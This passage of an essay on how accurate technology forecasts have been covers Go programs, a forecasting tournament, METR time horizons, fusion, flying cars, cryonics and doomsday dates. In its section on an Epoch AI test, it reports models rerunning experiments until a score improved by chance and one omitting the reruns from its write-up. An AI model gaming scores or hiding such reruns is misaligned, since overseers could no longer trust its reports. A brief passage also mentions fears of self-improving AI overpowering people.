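The pessimists had a sound argument. A chess player usually has about 35 legal moves to choose from, and a Go player about 250. Looking four moves ahead means considering about 1.5 million sequences in chess (35⁴) and 3.9 billion in Go (250⁴). A chess program can also estimate who is ahead by counting pieces, but Go has no such shortcut. David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, said in the same report that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go", and that a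 program would have to play smart, as a person does.

Fotland was right. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo searched ahead, but only along promising lines. One neural network, trained on expert games and then on games against itself, suggested moves to consider, and another estimated who would win from a given position. According to *Computer Go*, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in all five games in October 2015. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016, and the top-ranked Ke Jie in May 2017.

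The lag was under 19 years. Hut said "may", so his forecast is hard to refute strictly, but a century was a poor guess. As with atomic power in 1933, the weakness of the known method was poor evidence about how soon somebody would find another.

People much closer to the problem also guessed too late. In 2014 a Go program called Crazy Stone won one game without a handicap against Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a strong amateur, but lost the match. No stronger player had ever agreed to a serious contest with a program without giving it a handicap. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed that year that a program might need ten more years to beat a top professional without a handicap, but one did so in less than two.

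### The tournament of 2022

Hut's forecast is famous because it failed, so we can't use it to estimate how often such forecasts fail. It is better to ask many people the same questions beforehand and score all their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, did this in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 169 people, some of them experts in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, and others "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions in earlier tournaments.

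Participants answered 172 questions between June and October. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded both accuracy and written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. These rewards gave everyone an incentive to listen to the others rather than just hold a view.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers, and four of these concerned what AI systems would achieve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened in those four cases.

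| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school pupils, with six problems that usually require a proof. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six in 2025.

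A forecast of 2.3% is not a forecast of zero, and some unlikely outcomes are to be expected over 38 questions. The four AI results are more informative because all of them were better than people expected. If the four questions had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. The questions weren't independent, because better language models drove all four results. As with the IEA's flat solar forecasts, this is closer to one large surprise than to four.

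The tournament's forecasters also clearly overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters on both AI and green technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. The experts on the two subjects were mostly different people, but the pattern suggests that their better AI forecasts were partly due to a general tendency to expect change. Across all questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate.

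Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat either a rule that assumed no change or a rule that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and weak evidence suggests that the median beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule. A no-change rule can therefore match skilled forecasters over a mixed set of questions and still fail badly on the few about something that is changing fast.

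The AI results do not show who is right about larger dangers, because the institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their estimates of existential risk. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

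### Forecasts of change that came too early

Optimists about AI also have a long record of failed forecasts. In 1958 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. No machine was close to that in 1985, and none can do it now.

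Simon and Newell had also predicted that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. This came true decades late, though people can argue about which result first fulfilled it. In November 2026 Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Zvi reports in *AI #196*, a weekly review of AI news, that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

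The Riemann proof came after mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years without success, which had made it a fair example of Newcomb's "wonder long sought and never found". The proof does not by itself show that a status-quo forecast failed, because that would require someone to have predicted that AI would not manage it by a certain date.

Carmakers predicted much earlier dates than Simon and also missed them. In 2016 Ford announced that its cars would carry paying passengers without a steering wheel by 2021, but in 2022 it stopped funding the company developing the software. Elon Musk said in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and it did not. But Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and has since expanded to other cities.

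A forecast that AI will not do something can be wrong even when a forecast that it will not change how people live is right. A sceptic in 2016 might have predicted that no car would carry the public without a driver by 2021, and that most people would still be driving themselves. The first prediction would have been wrong, but the second would have been right and would still hold today.

### How long a task a model can complete

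Since 2025, forecasters have had a trend specific to AI to extrapolate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pays skilled professionals to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and finds the task length, measured in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) called this length the 50% time horizon, estimated it at about 50 minutes for the best model of March 2025, and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

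In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR report a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models, on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A level forecast made in March 2025 for November 2026 would have been 50 minutes. A trend forecast with a seven-month doubling time would have been 50 × 2^(20/7) minutes, or about six hours. Both were too low, the first by a factor of 32 and the second by a factor of 4.5. The change of tasks makes the comparison rough, but the distortion would have to be enormous for the level forecast to be right.

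The individual figures are very imprecise. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than twenty. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the estimate for its successor, Opus 4.6, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few remained that could show its limit. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the estimates had become noisier. The new tasks partly address this problem. No plausible error would hide the overall rise, since the model behind the first ChatGPT managed only tasks that take a programmer about 30 seconds.

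Even people who follow the figures closely have been wrong in both directions. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps to a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, the leading model that month, had a horizon of around three hours, and Greenblatt (2025) concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been only slightly faster than the historical rate. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and that help from AI probably explained most of the difference.

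That estimate is hard for outsiders to judge. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, but that the company removed the most important evidence from the published report. Anthropic said the material could have helped its competitors. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that much of the acceleration came from higher spending on research, which would mean that AI caused less of it.

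### Tests and real work

A model with a time horizon of 27 hours cannot necessarily replace an employee for 27 hours, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions. The people METR times know little about the project beforehand, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. Somebody who already knows the code might finish the same task much faster.

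In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often its agents succeed at its own researchers' tasks. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The 50% horizon for this work is therefore around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. If experienced staff work up to ten times faster than METR's newcomers, one would expect a gap of roughly this size, so the two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to.

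Ramez Naam, a writer on technology, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the tasks agents complete at OpenAI and Google are much shorter than METR's trend implies. He uses a stricter standard, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, and gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Estimates derived from METR's trend are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. His strongest criticism is of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, in which models would by now complete tasks that take people months. He calculates that it overstates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100 and that the gap is growing.

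Naam is right that the scenario's forecast was too fast on this measure. But his standard is harsh for reasons that have little to do with task length. If one task in six fails because the instructions were ambiguous or some other tool broke, a model can barely reach 80% even on short tasks. Naam adjusts for this, but only roughly. On another measure, the speed-up of research, Zvi interprets METR's findings at Anthropic as evidence that events are several months ahead of the same scenario. A detailed scenario contains many forecasts, so whether it seems accurate depends on which ones a reader checks.

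The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects from outside AI companies and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when researchers introduced the index in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. An employer who tried such agents in 2025 and concluded that they couldn't do this work would have been relying on evidence that was out of date about a year later. Claude Fable 5.2 still failed on most of the projects.

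### Inventing a training method

If AI could do AI research without people, progress might speed itself up, a process called recursive self-improvement. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested a small part of this ability for the research group Epoch AI. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way to train language models, and gave each 3,000 hours of processor time. They compared the results with a recent method invented by people, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen that method.

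Fable 5 produced no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied it from earlier work. The figure fell to 15% when the methods were compared over equal running time and the gain from breaking the task's rules was excluded. Both models had rerun nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance. Their transcripts show they knew what this would do, yet Sol left the reruns out of its write-up and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

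The training data of two newer models probably included descriptions of the human method. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score among the models. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too but stopped after some bad results. Neither matched the original, so the difficulty was partly in carrying out the idea, not only in finding it.

This was a single task, and it was demanding because a published method is an idea that worked, while most ideas that human researchers try do not. A human team with the same budget and no hint might well have failed too. Owen and Bye also note that progress has been "exceptionally fast" and that models a year older would have done far worse. But their result is consistent with others. METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon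 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

One reason may be how companies train the models. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check an answer immediately, so a company can let a model attempt millions of problems and reinforce whatever works. It is harder to train a model this way to choose research directions, because nobody can quickly check whether a direction was worth taking.

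### Rapid capabilities, slow institutions

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the best current argument for continuity in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and they accept nearly all of this progress. They call AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They also see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. Their main claim is about the world outside the laboratory, where they expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI, and so to set the pace of its effects.

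In medicine, for example, an enthusiast might say that AI will soon cure nearly every disease. A sceptic might answer that most of the time goes on clinical trials, which last for years however quickly somebody finds the molecule. If a new drug takes twelve years, four for discovery and eight for trials and approval, making discovery ten times faster cuts the total to 8.4 years. Even instant discovery would leave eight years, so speeding up discovery alone can never make the whole process more than 1.5 times as fast. In general, if a share q of the time goes on steps that AI does not speed up, the largest possible speed-up is 1/q.

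Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptic about the bottleneck, but think the sceptic should also ask whether regulators could make trials faster and what prevents researchers from testing more drugs by computer simulation. In terms of the formula, people can change q.

Narayanan and Kapoor had set out the position at greater length the year before, in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They used "normal" to cover major technologies such as electricity and the internet, not just minor ones. They argued that adoption lags invention by decades where mistakes are dangerous. Electricity is a good precedent, since American factories took about forty years to switch to electric motors because the large savings came only when owners rebuilt their factories around them.

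Narayanan and Kapoor estimate delay from how long past transformations took, so their argument does not rest on a success rate of zero. They also give a mechanism, which critics can examine step by step, as engineers could examine Newcomb's calculation about wings.

American productivity is consistent with their view so far. AI systems went from doing half-minute tasks to day-long ones in about four years, while growth in output per hour has only returned to its post-war average. The Riemann proof is also consistent with their view, because they expect such results and a proof can be correct without changing how hospitals work.

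A large and lasting jump in growth while institutions stay much as they are would count against their view. At 2.2% a year, output per hour doubles in about 32 years, and at 5% it would double in 14. Several years near 5%, without a recession to recover from, would be very hard to explain on their view. Rapid success at open-ended work would also count against it. In an experiment by Kapoor's group, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had written, and the group plans to repeat the experiment with newer models. AI research is a natural place to look for an early failure of their argument, because a company can reorganise its own laboratory without waiting for a regulator or a customer.

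The risk of harm is a more serious problem for this position. Adoption is slow because many people have to agree to it, but an attacker can act without that agreement. Ajeya Cotra of METR fears that AI systems that had improved themselves could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict" (quoted by Mother Jones). If such systems could do this, slow adoption by hospitals and caution among regulators would not delay the damage. Kapoor and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, since they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. But resilience also depends on institutions, which they say change slowly.

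Like Mill's stationary state, their forecast also cannot be scored until somebody attaches a rate and a period to "the speed of human and organizational change". Some of the people who expect sudden change have been more exact. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, said in November that an "intelligence explosion", meaning a rapid rise in AI's abilities as AI improves itself, now looks likely to come in 2027 after all. His forecast will have failed if 2027 passes without one. Others who share his fears mostly expect the extreme dangers to be a few years away.

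## Predicted things that have not arrived

Herbert Simon's deadline for machines that could do any human work passed in 1985. Many other predictions are much further overdue, and they are the best evidence for people who expect the world to go on roughly as it is. But a count of failed predictions does not show why the predicted things have not arrived. A predicted thing may be impossible or merely hard, hardly anyone may want to pay for it, or the person who predicted it may have had no way of knowing whether it would arrive.

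### Squaring the circle and perpetual motion

To square a circle is to construct a square of the same area using only a compass and an unmarked ruler. Greek geometers were already trying to do this in the fifth century BC. If the circle's radius is 1, the square needs sides of length √π. Starting from a length of 1, a compass and ruler can produce only lengths obtained by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Every such length is a solution of some polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that π is not a solution of any such equation. Anyone who could construct √π could multiply it by itself to construct π, so squaring the circle is impossible.

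The proof that the circle cannot be squared with ruler and compass would be equally convincing if only one person had ever tried. It rules out only constructions with those tools. Archimedes squared the circle with the help of a spiral, which nobody can draw with them alone.

Perpetual motion would violate the conservation of energy. A typical design is a wheel with hinged weights that swing outwards on the descending side, where they have more leverage. But at any moment fewer weights are on that side, and the two effects cancel. After a full turn each weight is back at its starting height, so gravity has supplied no net energy, while friction has removed some. Conservation of energy rules out every other design too, including future ones. The law is a generalisation from experience, so unlike Lindemann's theorem it could in principle be wrong. But the evidence for it includes nearly every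 careful measurement of energy since the 1840s, and the failed wheels are a tiny part of that evidence.

In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine proposals for squaring the circle or for perpetual motion machines. Lindemann did not prove that squaring the circle was impossible until 1882, and physicists had not yet stated the conservation of energy in its general form. The Academy based its decision about the circle partly on its experience that, in more than seventy years, nobody who had sent in a solution had understood the problem. That was a good reason to stop reading submissions, but it did not show that no solution existed.

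A similar policy about making gold would have looked just as sensible. Alchemists failed at it for centuries, and nineteenth-century chemists concluded that one element never turns into another, which is true of chemical reactions. But in 1919 Rutherford reported signs that fast particles from a radioactive source had broken up nitrogen nuclei, and physicists have since used an accelerator to turn lead into minute amounts of gold.

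### Fusion power

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. The nuclei repel each other, so the fuel has to be extremely hot, above 100 million degrees in many designs, and stay confined long enough for enough nuclei to fuse. The Sun runs on fusion, and American physicists had produced it in a bomb by 1952, so people knew it was possible.

In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that fusion would be producing useful electricity by 1975. Time reported that some scientists thought this highly optimistic, and that Bhabha insisted he was being conservative. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion a long-range project and expected uranium to remain the standard reactor fuel for some time unless there was an unforeseen breakthrough. Bhabha's date passed 51 years ago, but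 fusion still doesn't supply useful electricity, and uranium is still the standard reactor fuel.

No fusion experiment has produced more electricity than its own facility consumes, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026). Physicists measure progress by the gain, Q, the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. The National Ignition Facility in California, which fires lasers at a small target, first passed Q = 1 in December 2022, with a gain of 1.5 (Wurzel and Hsu, *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, 2025). In April 2025 it reached 4.13, when 2.08 megajoules of laser energy produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

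The lasers waste most of their electricity. TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026) puts the electricity they used for the 2022 shot at about 422 megajoules. If the record shot used about as much, it produced heat equal to only 2% of that electricity. With the same lasers, the gain would have to rise about fiftyfold to break even, and further to cover the losses in turning heat into electricity.

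A power station also has to run for long periods, with walls that survive intense heat and radiation. Most designs burn tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that the plant would have to produce, and so far researchers have done this only in laboratory conditions. Alain Bécoulet, chief scientist of the international project ITER, told the Financial Times that he expects experiments to produce substantial fusion power within a decade, but perhaps for no more than 20 seconds at a time. ITER (2024) has moved its first operation with deuterium and tritium, the two forms of hydrogen that fuse most easily, from 2035 to 2039.

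Fusion researchers have an old joke about how long a reactor will take. A contributor to Physics Today with 60 years' experience recalls that the promised wait always matched the age of the research programme, so it grew by a decade every decade. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke on 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* and concluded that it is wrong. Their fitted curve gives a wait for a first demonstration plant of 19.3 years at the start of the 1990s, 28.3 at the start of the 2000s, 27.8 at the start of the 2010s and 17.8 at the start of the 2020s.

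The implied dates are less encouraging: roughly 2011, 2030, 2040 and 2040. The expected date slipped by more than 25 years over two decades, then did not change over the next decade. That recent stability is encouraging, but the data are poor. Several of the 45 publications just repeat the joke, and Takeda and colleagues count the remark that fusion "has been 50 years away since I was a boy" as a forecast of 50 years.

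Companies are now promising much earlier dates. Helion has a contract to supply Microsoft from 2028, according to ABC Color's *La fusión nuclear acelera impulsada por la inversión privada* (2026). It plans to fuse deuterium with helium-3, though deuterium and tritium give a net energy gain far more easily than any other fuel, according to a Belfer Center note. In a Commonwealth Fusion Systems statement, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, Shankland (2026) expects the company's test machine to start within months and eventually to pass Q = 1. About 70% of fusion firms still expect commercial electricity by the 2030s, according to Banks's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026).

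Fusion companies have to raise money, and a distant date for fusion power makes that difficult. Steven Cowley, who directs the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, expects a pilot plant to produce more electricity than it uses by the late 2030s and a commercial reactor to follow around mid-century. His estimate seems safer than theirs.

The missed dates are good evidence that people who work on fusion underestimate how long it will take, but much weaker evidence that it will never arrive. According to Physics Today, engineers used to tell the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it.

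### Flying cars and supersonic airliners

In 1897, six years before the Wrights flew, one writer called the aeroplane the "horseless carriage of the next generation" (quoted in American Heritage). If a generation is thirty years, the forecast should have come true by 1927. In November 1926, just after Henry Ford had shown off a single-seat aeroplane weighing 350 pounds, experts assured readers of Popular Science that everyone would soon fly their own machine, according to the magazine's *Looking back at Henry Ford’s Flivver* (2001). Ford's aeroplane crashed in February 1928, killing its only test pilot and ending his plan for cheap mass flying (Smithsonian Magazine).

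The American engineer Moulton Taylor won official approval for a flying car in 1956, but only a handful were ever on the road. In 2026 Americans have more than 280 million road vehicles and roughly 200,000 small aircraft, but hardly any of these can both drive on roads and fly. Most companies now developing small electric aircraft intend them as air taxis.

The main obstacle to flying cars is the power needed to hover. A road supports a car's weight, but a hovering machine must constantly push air downwards. The minimum power required is √(W³/2ρA), where W is the machine's weight, ρ the density of air and A the area its rotors sweep. A 1.5-tonne machine with 20 square metres of rotor, already too wide for a traffic lane, needs at least 255 kilowatts, while a family car uses about 20 on a motorway. Wings reduce the power needed in forward flight, but they require a runway and somewhere to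 fold them. A driver whose engine fails can usually pull over, but a pilot can't. According to American Heritage, the enthusiasts of 1951, who expected a helicopter in every garage, did not consider how crowded the sky would be.

American forecasts in the 1960s put the market for supersonic airliners at about 500 aircraft by 1990. Congress stopped funding an American model in 1971, and only 14 Concordes, the Anglo-French model, entered airline service, flying from 1976 to 2003. Boom, an American company, flew a small test aircraft faster than sound in January 2025, but at the end of 2026 no airline has a supersonic aircraft in service.

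Concorde worked well as a machine, but it burned about as much fuel carrying 100 passengers across the Atlantic as a Boeing 747 did carrying 400. Its sonic boom also kept it to routes over the sea. That restriction was foreseeable. In 1964 the US government subjected Oklahoma City to more than 1,200 sonic booms over six months, and about a quarter of the residents said they could never get used to them.

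The forecasters had extended the trend in airliner cruising speeds, which rose from about 160 kilometres an hour in the mid-1920s to about 900 in 1958, or some 5% a year. Thirty more years at that rate would have taken them past 4,000. Airliners still cruise at about 900, so a 1958 forecast of no change has been right for 68 years, even though the trend looked as steady then as it later did for solar power.

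### Cryonics

In January 1967 a small group in California froze James Bedford, a retired psychology professor, shortly after he died of cancer. Cryonics organisations now replace much of the water in a body with a kind of antifreeze to limit ice damage, then store the body at −196°C. They have not revived any of the several hundred people they hold.

taw placed cryonics in two groups with dismal records, promises of very long life and predictions that depend on technology nobody is close to having, and could think of no group in which it did well. One commenter replied that grouping by a visible feature is informative only when the members also share the hidden features that decide the outcome. Cryonics shares its promise with the alchemists' elixir of life, but its advocates offer a physical explanation of how it might work, as heart surgeons do. Another commenter proposed a different group: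 technologies that bring people back from what doctors would once have called irreversible death. It includes heart transplants, defibrillators and cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), all of which succeeded.

The same commenter then raised the best objection to this list, that everything on it concerns the heart. A surgeon can replace a heart, which is a pump, but a replacement brain would be useless because it would not hold the person's memories. Somebody replied that some people who had drowned in icy water had recovered after as much as an hour without air.

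That example shows that a brain can stop working and start again, so a person doesn't depend on continuous brain activity. But cold protects a drowned person by slowing the damage, and doctors only have to warm the patient and restart the circulation. A cryonics patient has died of something, gone without oxygen, absorbed toxic chemicals and often cracked in the cold, and nobody knows how to repair any of this in a brain. Clinics routinely freeze and thaw human embryos, but an embryo is so small that it cools evenly and the antifreeze soaks through it quickly. Transplant research comes closer. In 2023 researchers in Minnesota rewarmed rat kidneys after up to 100 days at very low temperature and transplanted them, and the kidneys worked, but no one has done this with a whole mammal.

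Nobody has been revived from cryonic preservation, but this is very little evidence about whether revival is possible, because nobody has seriously attempted it. *Will Cryonics Work?*, an essay on the computer scientist Ralph Merkle's website, describes a proper trial, in which researchers freeze one group, leave a control group unfrozen and count the survivors a century later. It argues that people must judge from theory because they have to decide now. This is reasonable, but it also means that no failure in the next hundred years would count against the claim that cryonics will work. *Would You Like Another Plate of This?*, an essay from the cryonics veteran Mike Darwin's site Chronopause, concedes that cryonics "is not proven" and accepts this as a valid reason to refuse a costly procedure.

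The storage part of cryonics does have a track record. Everyone frozen before 1974 except Bedford later thawed, mostly because the money ran out. Today's organisations have done far better, but one with even a 1% chance of failing each year would have only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of lasting a century.

*How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman's review of forecasts by experts whom the American research institute RAND questioned in 1964, notes that people have yet to control ageing. Milder promises of longer life have come true. Average life expectancy worldwide has risen from about 30 years in 1800 to over 70, largely because far fewer children die. But nobody has matched the longest life on record, 122 years, which ended in 1997.

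### Dates for the end of the world

William Miller, an American preacher, calculated from the Bible that Christ would return by March 1844. When that did not happen, Miller's followers settled on 22 October. Harold Camping, a Californian broadcaster, announced that the saved would rise to heaven on 21 May 2011 and that the world would end that October. Every such date has passed without the predicted event.

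Another commenter on taw's post pointed out that if a prediction of human extinction had ever come true, nobody would be here to count it. People who look back will therefore find a success rate of zero for such predictions, however dangerous the world has been.

Suppose there are 2,000 inhabited planets. On half of them, a disaster that would kill everyone has a 1% chance of happening each century, and on the other half the chance is 20%. After twenty centuries, people survive on about 818 of the safer planets (1,000 × 0.99²⁰) and 12 of the more dangerous ones (1,000 × 0.80²⁰). Historians on all 830 report that no prediction of extinction has ever come true, so they cannot use that record to work out which kind of planet they live on.

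A good reply is that almost 99% of the surviving planets are safe, so a historian who regards herself as a random survivor should be fairly confident that hers is safe. Philosophers disagree about whether people who know of only one inhabited planet may reason like this. Even if they may, their evidence is only that people are still alive, and the number of failed prophecies adds nothing to it. Evidence that would exist whether or not anyone had survived is a better guide to the real danger. The Moon's craters, for example, record how often large objects hit it while Earth was under the same bombardment.

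The effect applies only to predictions of disasters that would leave no witnesses. Camping expected great earthquakes on 21 May and months of suffering before the end, so billions of people would have noticed if he had been right. The events Miller predicted would have been just as conspicuous, so both failures count in full.

The prophets also contradict one another. If 200 people name 200 different days for an event that can happen only once, at least 199 of them are wrong, and we know this before any of those days arrive. Most of the prophets claimed to find the date in the same few texts. Since nearly everyone who uses this method gets a different answer, it is not a reliable way to find the date, however great the true danger is.

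This conclusion applies only to that method, not to warnings from a different one. In December 2004 astronomers gave the asteroid Apophis a chance of up to 2.7% of hitting the Earth in 2029, then ruled out that impact after more observations. In October 2008 they used the same kind of calculation to predict that a very small asteroid would hit the atmosphere over Sudan within a day, and it did.

### Telling the cases apart beforehand

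A forecaster can begin by asking whether anything rules the thing out, and whether that rule applies to what people are proposing. Lindemann's proof rules out squaring the circle by any construction with ruler and compass, and the conservation of energy rules out every perpetual-motion wheel. But the chemists' rule that one element cannot be turned into another applied only to chemical methods, and Newcomb's calculation about wings applied only to enlarged copies of one design. Even experts sometimes skip this step. One member of RAND's 1964 panel expected people to control gravity and lift enemy troops off the ground. Bauman notes that Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, were surprised that the other experts did not reject the idea outright.

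It also helps to know whether anything already does what the inventor wants to do. Birds flew and the Sun ran on fusion, so flight and fusion were possible. Cryonics has only a partial precedent. The drowned people who recovered show that a stopped brain can restart, but no mammal has been revived from the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

If a predicted technology is possible, the useful evidence about when it will arrive is a measurement that is approaching a known threshold. For flight, Chanute had the weight of engines per horsepower. Fusion researchers have several such measurements, including the product of the fuel's density, its temperature and the time it keeps its heat, although Wurzel and Hsu warn that a high product means little if the temperature is wrong. Bhabha had no such series of measurements in 1955, when much fusion research was still secret, so he had little basis for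 naming a year. Cryonics has no agreed measure of how close anyone is to reviving a brain.

Flying cars and Concorde pass all of these checks, since engineers built both. Forecasters also needed to ask who would buy them at their price and who would put up with the noise. Figures for fuel use and sonic booms were available in the 1960s, before any airline had flown passengers at supersonic speed.

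## How accurate such forecasts have been and how fast they failed

The astronomer Simon Newcomb expected a watchmaker to build the first flying machine. People remember his articles on flight because the Wright brothers flew, and few would know of them today if flight had taken another fifty years. Collections of bad predictions contain only failures, so the success rate of status-quo forecasts in them would be zero even if nearly all such forecasts came true. Some of the entries are also fictitious.

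### The patent commissioner

Charles Duell, who ran the US Patent Office in 1899, supposedly said that "Everything that can be invented has been invented". Samuel Sass, a retired General Electric librarian, saw the line in magazine advertisements in 1985 and asked the advertiser, TRW, for the source. In *A Patently False Patent Myth* (1989), he reports that TRW referred him to two books, one from 1981 that gave no source and one from 1984 that had copied the line from it.

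Duell's real report for 1899 is optimistic. He noted that yearly patents had risen from 435 in 1837 to 25,527, including a rise of about 3,000 in the last year. He also asked Congress to improve the patent system. Aviation Safety quotes him as expecting the new century to make all earlier inventions look "totally insignificant".

The story may have grown out of a sentence by an earlier commissioner, Henry Ellsworth, who told Congress in 1843 that the progress of invention seemed to "presage the arrival of that period when human improvement must end". Ellsworth was exaggerating for effect, and in the same report he listed fields where he expected more patents. The exact words attributed to Duell appeared as a joke around the time he supposedly said them, in a sketch in Punch's Almanack for 1899 where an office boy says them to a visiting genius. Popik reprints the sketch in *Everything that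 can be invented has been invented*. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, found no significant evidence that either commissioner made such a claim.

Newcomb's articles and the New York Times editorials of 1903 are genuine, so one false story does not discredit the rest. But to find a success rate, researchers have to collect forecasts regardless of how they turned out.

### Samples that include the successes

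In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared American predictions from those years about new technologies and their effects with what had happened by the 1970s. He found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. He also sorted the predictions into 18 areas of technology. According to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, the share Wise judged right ranged from 18% for housing to 78% for new materials, with a median of 45% across the areas.

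Wise's most important result for the dispute on LessWrong is that predictions of a continuing status quo were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. Yudkowsky had joked that forecasts of continuity never succeed. If every status-quo forecast in Wise's sample had failed, he would almost certainly have noticed, even if there were only ten of them. Ten forecasts that each have a 45% chance of success would all fail only about one time in 400.

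A statistical test can miss a moderate difference, so the result does not show that the two kinds of forecast were equally good. Wise's scoring also somewhat favoured predictions of change. One with no deadline could count as right if the change was still under way, whereas the passage of time could only hurt a prediction that something would never happen. And people seldom publish a forecast that things will stay the same unless somebody is trying to change them, so Wise's status-quo forecasts were probably harder than the ones people rely on every day.

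Technical experts did little better than other people in his sample, and specialists in the relevant field did no better. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Flying cars fit this pattern, since engineers have built them but they haven't changed how people commute.

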